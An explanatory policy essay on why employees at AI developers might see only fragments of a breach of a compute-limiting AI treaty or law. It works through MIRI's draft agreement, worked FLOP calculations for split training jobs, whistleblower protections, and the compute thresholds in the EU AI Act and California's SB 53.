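# How staff could see parts of an AI treaty breach without recognizing it

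## Why one employee rarely sees a whole breach

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states would make promises about how they, and the companies under their control, build or use AI systems. States that sign one will want verification, a way to find out whether the others keep their promises. Satellites can photograph data centers and inspectors can visit them. Proposals for verification often also count on some of the people who work there becoming whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing in their own organization. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes whistleblowers among ten methods for detecting a breach, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verification.

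Here, an insider is anyone, including a contractor, whose work gives them first-hand knowledge of AI development or of the machines it runs on. The verifier is the international body or state that checks whether others are keeping the agreement. The inspected party is the state or company being checked (some papers call it the "Prover"). An insider could work on a forbidden project for months without being able to tell that it is forbidden, mostly because of what an AI agreement would probably measure.

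### What an agreement would count

To train an AI model, a developer repeatedly feeds it data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. A training run is a computation that changes those parameters. Where one run ends and the next begins depends on the wording of the rule. Each arithmetic step in a run, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Total FLOP measures how much computation a run used. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros.

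Nobody needs to count the steps one by one. A simple estimate multiplies four things:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP per second × fraction of that speed achieved × running time in seconds

A modern AI chip has a top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If 10,000 of these chips ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty or a ban applies. A declaration is what the inspected party has told the verifier about its chips, sites or training runs. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and strategy, combines both in a model agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, and an undeclared or unmonitored run above it would be a breach. The UN Scientific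 Advisory Board describes a similar system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training, and the company that rents out the chips checks the notice before granting access.

The main reason to count computation, even though people worry about what the finished model can do, is that computation depends on physical objects. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power, few companies have enough of it, big clusters are easy to detect, computation can be measured, and suppliers can withhold chips. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

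Computation is an imperfect measure because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount. A run that complies could therefore still produce the outcome an agreement set out to prevent, as the War on the Rocks article notes. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computation today, though they probably could after five years of serious effort. Until then, a verifier would presumably rely more on people.

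### Objects, sums and mismatches

Some treaties ban physical objects. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Once the deadline for destroying them had passed, a single working missile was a breach, and a guard who knew the rule and what the missile looked like could recognize the breach without any other information.

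The War on the Rocks article borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. An AI cluster has something in common with both. Its thousands of chips and its power and cooling equipment make it conspicuous, but the same chips may serve paying customers, permitted research or a military program. A technician would see the same racks in each case. The article suggests that to establish that a run stayed under a threshold, a monitor might want the chip inventory, the way the chips connect, how busy they were, the network traffic and the training workload itself. Few employees would have all of this information.

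Suppose a treaty forbids training above 10^25 FLOP, and a company splits the work into six jobs, each on 2,000 of the chips described above for 29 days. Each job comes to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the limit. If all six feed the same model and the rule counts them together, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the company has broken the treaty. But the engineer minding each job sees a job well under the limit. The six engineers may also work in different cities. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers will be able to spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency. The War on the Rocks article describes a hidden cluster as a problem of detection, but a run spread across firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Employees are well placed to help with detection, but accounting requires someone with access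 to the records for the whole run.

A breach would be even harder for one employee to notice if the treaty limited a proportion. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to slow AI down by shifting companies' computing power away from research that makes models more capable. In their illustration, such research falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. The company would log each workload's type and chip time in a database, and the percentages would be calculated from those records. Under a 20 percent cap, one ordinary experiment could put the company over the limit, and the researcher running it would see nothing different on their screen.

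Some breaches consist of a mismatch between an activity and its paperwork. Under a declare-first agreement, a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is lawful if the company declared it and submitted to monitoring, and a breach if the company didn't declare it. The computation is the same in both cases. This is partly true of hidden data centers too. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorized data centers as one of the two main violations to look for, along with unauthorized training, and they count local residents among the people who might report one. A resident can see a large building go up, but hasn't seen the country's declaration and so can't tell whether the building is listed in it.

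### What an insider may be missing

An insider may lack three things. The first is knowledge of the rest of the activity (the case of unknown facts). For example, an engineer does one of the six jobs above without knowing that the other five exist. A company can cause this deliberately through compartmentalization, which means dividing work so that each person knows only what their task requires. It can also happen without bad intent, since large organizations divide work anyway and AI companies have trade secrets to protect.

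Second, an employee may not know the agreement's terms. A researcher may know the exact size of her training run but not that further training of an old model counts toward the limit. Such definitions are not easy to write, let alone learn. Dean and Larsen devote a whole supplement to where research into capabilities stops and other research starts.

Third, an employee may not know what the inspected party declared. For example, a technician may know that a cluster holds 20,000 chips and that the company had to declare it, but not that the company declared only 12,000.

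Whether the rule, the facts or the declaration matters most would depend on how the agreement is built. A flat ban above some threshold makes the declaration less important, because an oversized run is a breach regardless of what anyone reported. If the agreement instead requires developers to declare runs first, whether a run is a breach depends on the declaration. The rule is the easiest to supply, since a verifier could publish it or an employer could include it in staff training. The facts and the declaration are harder to supply because companies and states guard that information, sometimes for good reasons. The War on the Rocks article warns that monitoring data could reveal to a rival how quickly a state can mobilize computing power and which facilities do national security work. Giving every employee the full picture would carry a similar risk.

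Some people do see the whole breach, including whoever schedules jobs on the cluster, whoever pays the power bill, and whoever leads the training of a large model and so has a good idea of its size. But they are few, and they probably work closely with whoever decided to cheat. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy measures and keeping the organization small among the ways to defeat whistleblowers, and both would shrink this group further. Employees can also notice some signs without seeing the whole breach. For example, an order to keep a job out of the logs ought to look odd to anyone who receives it.

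### Noticing comes before reporting

Recognition is an insider's judgment that something they have seen may be a breach. *Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985), whose definition of whistleblowing many later researchers adopted, describes whistleblowing as a series of decisions. The observer first decides whether the activity is wrongful, then whether to report it, and if they do, the organization decides how to respond. An employee who watches a colleague pocket cash makes the first decision almost instantly, but the engineer with one job out of six may never consider whether the activity is wrongful.

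Most proposed help for whistleblowers applies only once someone suspects a breach. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments protect whistleblowers by law, pay for verified information, set up secure and anonymous channels, provide legal support, and cooperate across borders. These measures make reporting safer or more attractive, but they can't prompt a report from an employee who has noticed nothing.

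Financial rewards might be a partial exception, since they give people a reason to look. American securities law entitles whistleblowers to 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. A reward of that size could make an engineer curious about what the neighboring team is running, but it wouldn't give her access to that team's logs.

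One of their suggestions is to interview employees regularly in person, because an employer might physically or digitally block staff from contacting a verifier. Interviews may be even more useful for combining what different employees know. An interviewer who asked all six engineers what they ran last month could add up their answers, even if none of the six had suspected a breach.

### Where agreements stand in late 2026

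As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting training computation appears to be in force, so every claim about how insiders would fare under one is inferred from proposals and from other fields. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, written after the November US elections, Wiblin still treats it as uncertain whether the United States will ever push for an AI treaty with China.

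In September, the United States and China did agree to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. China's foreign ministry also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a way to notify each other of incidents, but not comprehensive governance of AI. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round.

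Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who wondered whether a system broke the agreement would have no published text to check it against.

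The Trump White House also has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. None of these milestones limits how much computation a company may use for training.

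There is no AI treaty to observe, so most of the evidence comes from six other sources. A draft international agreement contains training limits specific enough to compare with the training jobs that individual engineers run. Laws in Europe and the United States attach duties to compute thresholds, so some AI staff already work near one. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, and it gave workers cover stories. Google employees discovered and fought over two projects that most of their colleagues had known nothing about: Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Nuclear inspectors, banks and chip exporters use lists of indicators, which are observable signs that are more likely if a breach is happening than if it is not. Finally, one proposal would have staff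 check their employer's declaration against what they know, which would give them the information an insider is otherwise least likely to have.

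## A draft agreement's training limits, seen job by job

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI, published the full text of a draft agreement to halt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China, with notes on the reasoning behind them. It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No state has signed the draft, and Scher and colleagues call many of its numbers guesses, though MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeats the main ones unchanged. These numbers make it possible to work out what the person running a training job of a given size could tell about a breach.

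A new organization, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would verify compliance. It would receive reports of training and keep a register of chips. It would answer to an Executive Council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would share everything it learns with both countries.

### The limits and the definitions behind them

The draft has four numbers that matter to someone working on a training job:

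- 10^24 FLOP: no training run may exceed this.
- 10^23 FLOP: no post-training run may exceed this.
- 10^22 FLOP: a state must report any training run above this to the CTB before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve it in writing.
- 16 H100-equivalents: any larger cluster of AI chips must stand in a facility that the state has declared to the CTB.

Training below 10^22 FLOP needs neither a report nor approval. Above that, the report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist.

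The CTB may authorize exceptions to the bans, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and some of these may go above 10^24 FLOP. An employee who sees a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP therefore can't be sure it is a breach without knowing whether the CTB has exempted it. The head of the CTB may also change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer. An employee who learned the limits in a training course may therefore be relying on one that has since changed.

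The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training is any training run after that. All training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect also counts as post-training, whatever the developer calls it.

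So the same job can face a limit ten times lower if the model is old. The drafters explain that many existing models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train (between 50 and 100 by mid-2025), and that developers have released many of these for anyone to download. Nobody can take back the released models, but an agreement can still forbid large modifications to them.

Read literally, the 10^23 FLOP limit covers the post-training of every model, old or new, but according to the notes, it is "meant to apply" to models from before the agreement. Suppose a company pre-trains a new model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and then post-trains it with another 2 × 10^23. The text forbids the post-training, while the notes suggest it is allowed because the total stays well under 10^24. An engineer who knew every fact about this project still couldn't say whether it was a breach.

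AI chips can store each number in more or fewer bits, and they calculate faster with fewer. Under the draft, a run's FLOP count is either the number of operations in the format the developer used or their equivalent in a 16-bit format called FP16, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower the count.

The draft agreement measures clusters in Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs 989 trillion FP16 operations per second. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links, or work together over a network. The limit is sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary servers in one building, with eight H100s each, are over the limit.

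This part of the draft is the closest to a treaty about objects, since a technician can count sixteen chips. But the technician can't see the register, which the state must update at least every 90 days and which lists the location, type and number of chips in each cluster.

Someone who looks after a cluster too small to declare also can't assume that nothing on it could break the agreement. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. At that rate, the same chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the limit on post-training, in 73 days.

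### Six jobs on an older model

In this invented example, a company finished a language model before the agreement took effect and now wants to improve it. The company trains the model further in six consecutive jobs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP each, on 512 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed.

Speed of each chip: 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.96 × 10^14 FLOP per second

Chip time for one job: 5 × 10^22 ÷ (3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 1.26 × 10^8 chip-seconds, or about 35,100 chip-hours

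Running time for one job: 35,100 ÷ 512 ≈ 68.6 hours, or 2.9 days

All six jobs come to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and about 210,600 chip-hours, and they take about 17 days.

Because the model is older than the agreement, every job counts as post-training. Each job uses five times the reporting threshold and half the ban threshold, so on its own it is lawful if the state reported it and the inspectors approved it. If the six jobs count as one run, they total three times the ban threshold. The first two total exactly 10^23 FLOP, which is still allowed, and the third exceeds the limit almost as soon as it starts.

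The engineer who runs job three knows how many chips she has and how long they will run, so she can work out that her job will use around 5 × 10^22 FLOP. If she knows the rule, she also knows that somebody should have reported the job, but she can't tell whether anybody did. The inspectors who approve a run must be physically present at the training facility, while she may start the job from a distant office and never meet them. They must give their approval in writing, but the draft doesn't require anyone to show it to the engineer who starts the run.

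She would find it even harder to suspect that the company has broken the ban, because she would have to know that the other jobs exist, that they trained the same model, and that the agreement adds them together.

Even the size of a single job is hard to judge from outside. Suppose the cluster's operator knows only that job three used 35,100 chip-hours. If the job used 16-bit numbers and ran at 40 percent of top speed, it performed 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The drafters' estimates assume 8-bit numbers, which double the speed of an H100, and 50 percent of top speed. Under those assumptions, the same chip-hours would yield about 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, and the job would break the ban on its own. The operator would need to know the number format and the efficiency to estimate the job's size from its chip-hours.

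### When do jobs add up?

The draft has no rule for when several jobs count as one training run, though a few passages come close. The definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", in which a developer trains many trial versions of a model with different settings to find out which works best. Here, at least, the drafters seem to treat many jobs as one run. The definition also includes curriculum training, in which a model learns from material in a planned order, and six jobs in sequence might fit that description.

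The notes support the same reading. They describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests adding up all the computation that went into the model. But the ban applies to a "training run", and the estimate of total FLOP that a state must submit is for one run. A company's lawyer could argue that six jobs with six start dates are six runs, and none of the fifteen articles clearly rules this out.

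The gap is a little surprising because the drafters did think about splitting when they wrote the rules on chips. A state may not break up a cluster to bring it below the limit of sixteen, and it may not rotate small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. There is no matching sentence about jobs. Perhaps that is simply what a first draft looks like. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a warning that its authors are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The newer text also lets the CTB revise technical definitions, subject to a veto by the Executive Council, so the CTB could supply the missing rule without reopening the agreement. (Laws already in force have counting rules of their own, which the next section covers.)

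The choice of rule would decide how much an employee has to know to recognize a breach. If the CTB added together all jobs that serve a common plan, the engineer would need to know what her managers intend, which they might not tell her.

The engineer would need to know less if the limit applied to the total further training each model had received. If each job starts from the version the previous job produced, the version from job three has had 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP of further training, which is over the limit regardless of anyone's plans. If all six jobs instead start from the original model, each of the six resulting models has had only 5 × 10^22 FLOP of further training, although the six jobs together might still count as a hyperparameter search. The engineer knows which file her job started from but may not know that file's history. A company could store a running total of FLOP with every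 saved version of a model, so that she would only have to read it.

A verifier can also look for chip-hours that a company hasn't accounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a breach. In the invented example, the cluster had about 210,600 chip-hours available over those 17 days. If the company accounts for only one job, some 175,500 are left over, enough for 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The verifier can see that something is missing without having heard of the other five jobs.

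If this worked, much less would depend on the staff. But Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to classify what chips are doing when their owner is trying to mislead, and that a limit on large training runs looks difficult to verify overall. They are more hopeful about whistleblower programs and interviews, which they expect to be effective for checking many kinds of claims.

### Six people and one total

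If the company honestly reported all six jobs, the CTB would have the code, the data and a FLOP estimate for each, and could add up the estimates itself. Employees matter most when reports are missing or false, so suppose the company reported only the first job. Suppose also that the CTB has filled the gap in the draft by deciding that successive training of one older model counts as a single run, and that everyone except the finance officer has heard of this decision. The table lists what six people in the company would see. Each may lack several things, and the third column names the most important one for that person.

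| Role | What this person sees | Missing piece | One fact that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training engineer on job three | The code, the starting version, the chips and the running time of one job | Facts | The starting version had already received 10^23 FLOP of further training |
| Data engineer | Six batches of training data, all for the same older model | Facts | The total FLOP that the company spent training on the six batches |
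| Cluster operator | Six large training jobs in a row from the same team | Declaration | The CTB received a report of only one of them |
| Evaluator | Six versions of an older model, each with higher test scores than the last | Facts | The total FLOP between the original model and the sixth version |
| Finance officer | A charge for 210,600 chip-hours of further training on one older model | Rule | At this efficiency, the ban begins at about 70,200 chip-hours |
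| Compliance officer | The agreement, the CTB's decision and the one report | Facts | The cluster's log lists six jobs on that model |

The facts in the last column are short, and each person on the list could understand theirs without training in machine learning. In each case, someone else in the company or at the CTB already knows the fact. The cluster operator and the compliance officer could settle the matter in a five-minute conversation by comparing the log with the report. A later section discusses a proposal that would let staff make roughly this comparison.

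Some of these staff have weaker evidence than it appears. The evaluator sees scores rise, but better data or prompting can also raise them, so the rise is poor evidence of how much computation was used. The finance officer sees the full total on one page but has the least reason to question it, because the amount is small for a large AI company. In a post explaining the thresholds, MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around a million dollars. At that rate, all six jobs would cost about $300,000, or about $50,000 each.

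The cluster operator is probably the most useful witness, since they see the separate jobs and know that they belong together. But the operator can't tell from the six jobs alone whether the company has breached the agreement, because the jobs would look the same on screen if the company had reported them all and the CTB had granted an exception.

### Research bans without a number

The drafters cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well as training. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many sites outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. The CTB would classify this research as "controlled", which states must monitor and make available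 for its review, or "prohibited", which states must prevent.

The engineer on job three lacked facts about other people's work, but a researcher may know everything about her own experiment and still be unable to say whether it is legal, because the test is a matter of degree. The draft restricts research on training methods if it would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation that superintelligence requires. It allows research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, as long as that research doesn't advance general abilities.

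In another invented case, a researcher working on software that reads X-rays finds a way to train it with 30 percent less computation, then notices that the method also works on language models. At the historical rate of a threefold drop per year, a 30 percent saving equals about four months of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold by itself, according to the estimate the drafters use. Her saving is therefore closer to ordinary progress than to a dramatic reduction. But if two other teams each find a method as good, and the three savings combine fully, the required computation falls to about a third, which is a whole year's progress. As with the six jobs, no single finding is large, and nobody has been told to add them up.

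Other parts of Article VIII depend on why the work is done, such as its restriction on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the FLOP thresholds. A programmer who writes code for training across several data centers may not know whether her employer wants it for evasion or because no single building has enough power. The article also bars states and their citizens from assisting prohibited research by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it, so a lecturer or a grants officer could be involved in a breach without running an experiment.

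The drafters know that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. Scher (2025) acknowledged this in a talk on an earlier version of the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* In June, Scher (2026) argued in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt has to cover computation, algorithms and data together, so that progress in one doesn't undo the limits on another. If that is right, an agreement can't avoid the problem by limiting FLOP and leaving research alone.

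One part of the draft turns this vague rule into something staff can check. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the Whitelist, which MIRI explains would be methods that existed before the agreement. If an engineer finds an unlisted method in the code for a run of that size, she has a reason to ask questions without having to decide whether the method is dramatic. She would need to be able to read the list, but the draft doesn't specify whether the CTB would publish it.

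### Whom to ask, and who is safe to report

The draft gives researchers fairly good ways to learn where the boundaries are. Under Article VIII, the CTB's Research Controls division would interpret the categories and answer questions about them from researchers and organizations. Under Article IX, each state would have an agency that keeps in touch with people working near the restricted areas and explains the categories to them. The same agency would run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries, which the X-ray researcher could use to report her trick.

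Monitoring individuals looks feasible for the technical staff of the top AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are around 5,000 of them, and an agency could plausibly know most of them by name. It is much less feasible for the chip industry, which Article VIII also covers and whose leading companies employ about a million people. The drafters suggest that monitoring companies might be cheaper there.

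Article IV, which sets the numerical training limits, has no such service for answering questions, and its duties fall on states. An engineer who wonders whether six jobs count as one run has no office to ask under that article, although her question has a more definite answer than one about research controls. Extending the Research Controls service to training limits would cost little and would help staff recognize breaches more than many more ambitious proposals would.

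Article IX also allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, and lets states place auditors inside high-risk organizations. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This is a reasonable safeguard against foreign spying or bullying, but it works badly if the home state is cheating, because a researcher may not want to mention job three in front of a government official.

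Article X protects whistleblowers. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials, as well as family members and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them. To qualify, a person must act in good faith and give the coalition or a member state "credible information" about an actual, attempted or planned violation, or about another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. The listed examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited training and false declarations. States may not punish whistleblowers with measures such as dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment or travel bans, and confidentiality agreements don't apply to their reports. The CTB would run confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

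The article does not provide for payment. The drafters say states could add rewards but worry that this would look like paying citizens to turn against their own countries.

These terms are generous to someone who knows what she has seen, but it is less clear how they apply to the engineer on job three. She has a 5 × 10^22 FLOP job and a feeling that it may not be the only one, and it is uncertain whether that counts as credible information about a violation. The good-faith requirement suggests that she would keep her protection after an honest mistake, but the draft doesn't address reports that turn out to be wrong. It also doesn't address someone who only asks a question, or who looks through a colleague's logs to find out whether there is anything to report, although a person with one piece out of six would naturally do these things first.

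The drafters' confidence in whistleblowers seems to rest mostly on chips. They rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international efforts to find hidden clusters of every size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. They add that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would probably involve many people, any of whom might talk. This is persuasive for chips, because a cooling technician who has worked in an undeclared building full of servers can describe it, and an inspector can go and look. The draft has no similar rating for finding a forbidden total of FLOP. The number of people involved matters less there, because staff who each know about only one lawful-looking job don't know enough to report a breach.

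### Are the limits too low?

Published criticism of the thresholds has focused on how low they are. A commenter on MIRI's post on the discussion site LessWrong noted that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26, and warned that a ban at 10^24 might meet pushback as outside the range of acceptable policy. The commenter still hoped the proposal would succeed, and thought that recent backtracking by regulators might instead make people want a stricter halt. The commenter also suspected that lawmakers had chosen their numbers more for political reasons than for safety. A co-author replied that the post could be useful on this point, since it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

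Another commenter raised the possibility that someone could build superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, which the commenter put at 27 hours on a single H100. No one could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter thought a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing one.

MIRI argues for low limits because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would take, and by the time a developer has trained and tested one, it may be too late. The post compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake. It also expects the agreement to take effect one or two years after publication, when 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a more capable model. The post acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000, but MIRI chose not to give this much weight. It also concedes that clusters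 of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

That reply answers the first commenter better than the second. If training runs far below 10^22 FLOP could be dangerous, a limit at 10^24 may not be enough, and there is no practical way to set it much lower. The draft's research bans partly address this worry by aiming to stop people from finding the method that would make such a small run dangerous. But staff would find those bans the hardest part of the agreement to apply.

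Low training limits can make a breach easier or harder for staff to recognize. A reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover many modest experiments, since a run of that size costs about $10,000 at MIRI's price of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP. Engineers at a large company might then handle reports and written approvals every week, and a job without paperwork would stand out. The low limit on post-training makes a breach harder to recognize. At 10^23 FLOP, a forbidden run costs about $100,000, finishes within a week on 512 chips, and looks like ordinary work to everyone involved. If the ban started at 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times higher, hundreds of people would know that a large run was under way. They might still not know whether it was allowed, but they would know there was something to ask about.

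## Compute thresholds already in law in Europe and the United States

No country has adopted the draft agreement's limits, but the European Union and California already have compute thresholds in force. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets its at 10^26. Both laws allow training runs of any size, but a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. To recognize a breach, an employee must therefore know both that a run is over the threshold and that her employer failed to carry out the resulting duties.

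### Europe's threshold and the two-week notice

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. If training such a model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, the law presumes that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider, the company that develops it and offers it in the EU, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

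The threshold creates only a presumption. A company may argue that its model is above the threshold but not among the most advanced, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may place a smaller model under the same duties. The threshold is also becoming outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to exceed it within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to the update that experts and EU governments wanted. The Commission's *Article 51* page still lists 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. If exceeding the threshold becomes routine, more staff will work on training runs that the rule covers, but fewer will notice anything unusual about them.

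A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that companies allocate chips well before a large run, so they should estimate the total compute before it starts. If the estimate is over the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is under, they have to keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in development or use. A company could therefore break the rule before the run starts, and the people who planned the run would be the first able to notice.

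The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

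### Which computation counts

The draft agreement left open when several jobs add up to one run. The European Commission has largely resolved this question by counting compute per model. The count starts with the model's large pre-training run and includes all later development by the same provider. Under this rule, the six jobs in the previous section would count together with the original pre-training, regardless of whether the managers had planned them as one project.

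Providers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's abilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training material made by another AI model), unless that data is publicly available. Discarded data counts too, so a team that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100.

A company may leave out of its compute total any tests of the finished model, experiments that produced only knowledge for its researchers, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. It may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model whose abilities it passes on to a smaller one. An employee who added up everything on the cluster's monthly bill would therefore get too high a total and might report a breach that never happened.

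The company's estimate has to be accurate to within 30 percent, in its own best judgment. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. An employee whose own calculation comes out slightly above the threshold therefore has poor evidence that anyone lied. The assumptions behind the estimate, which the Commission expects companies to document, would be better evidence. For example, it would be hard to explain the omission of a whole cluster as a rounding error.

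According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The modifier may not know that figure, because the original developer may never have published it. In that case, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for models in the most advanced class.

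This fallback would be worth copying in a treaty because it gives people a standard number to use when they don't know the real one. The engineer on job three didn't know how much further training her starting version had already received. A rule could require her to assume, say, half the limit unless the file's records showed otherwise, and she would then know when to ask.

### The American laws at 10^26

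California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point" operations, as quoted in the National Law Review, so developers can't avoid the law by using integer arithmetic. The total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That wording doesn't settle whether computation used for synthetic data counts.

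METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, has compared the European and American laws. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report serious incidents to the state, and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. METR lists no duty to tell California that a run has crossed the threshold.

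Some breaches are therefore easier for staff to see in California than in Europe. The framework and the model reports are on the company's website, so an engineer can compare them with what she sees at work. The European notice goes to the Commission, and she may not know whether anyone sent it. California also covers some models that Europe doesn't. A European notice is due only for a model that the company offers or will offer in the EU, while SB 53 applies once training starts, even if the company never sells the model.

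New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR reports that it covers the same developers as SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. The act requires a more detailed framework than SB 53 does, and companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. From January 2027, large developers must have a disclosure statement on file with the state to operate a frontier model there, and from 2028 they must hire an independent auditor every year.

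California's lawmakers seem to have recognized that such thresholds can be hard to apply. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a list of factors in the law, including the "complexity of determining whether a person or foundation model is covered" and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

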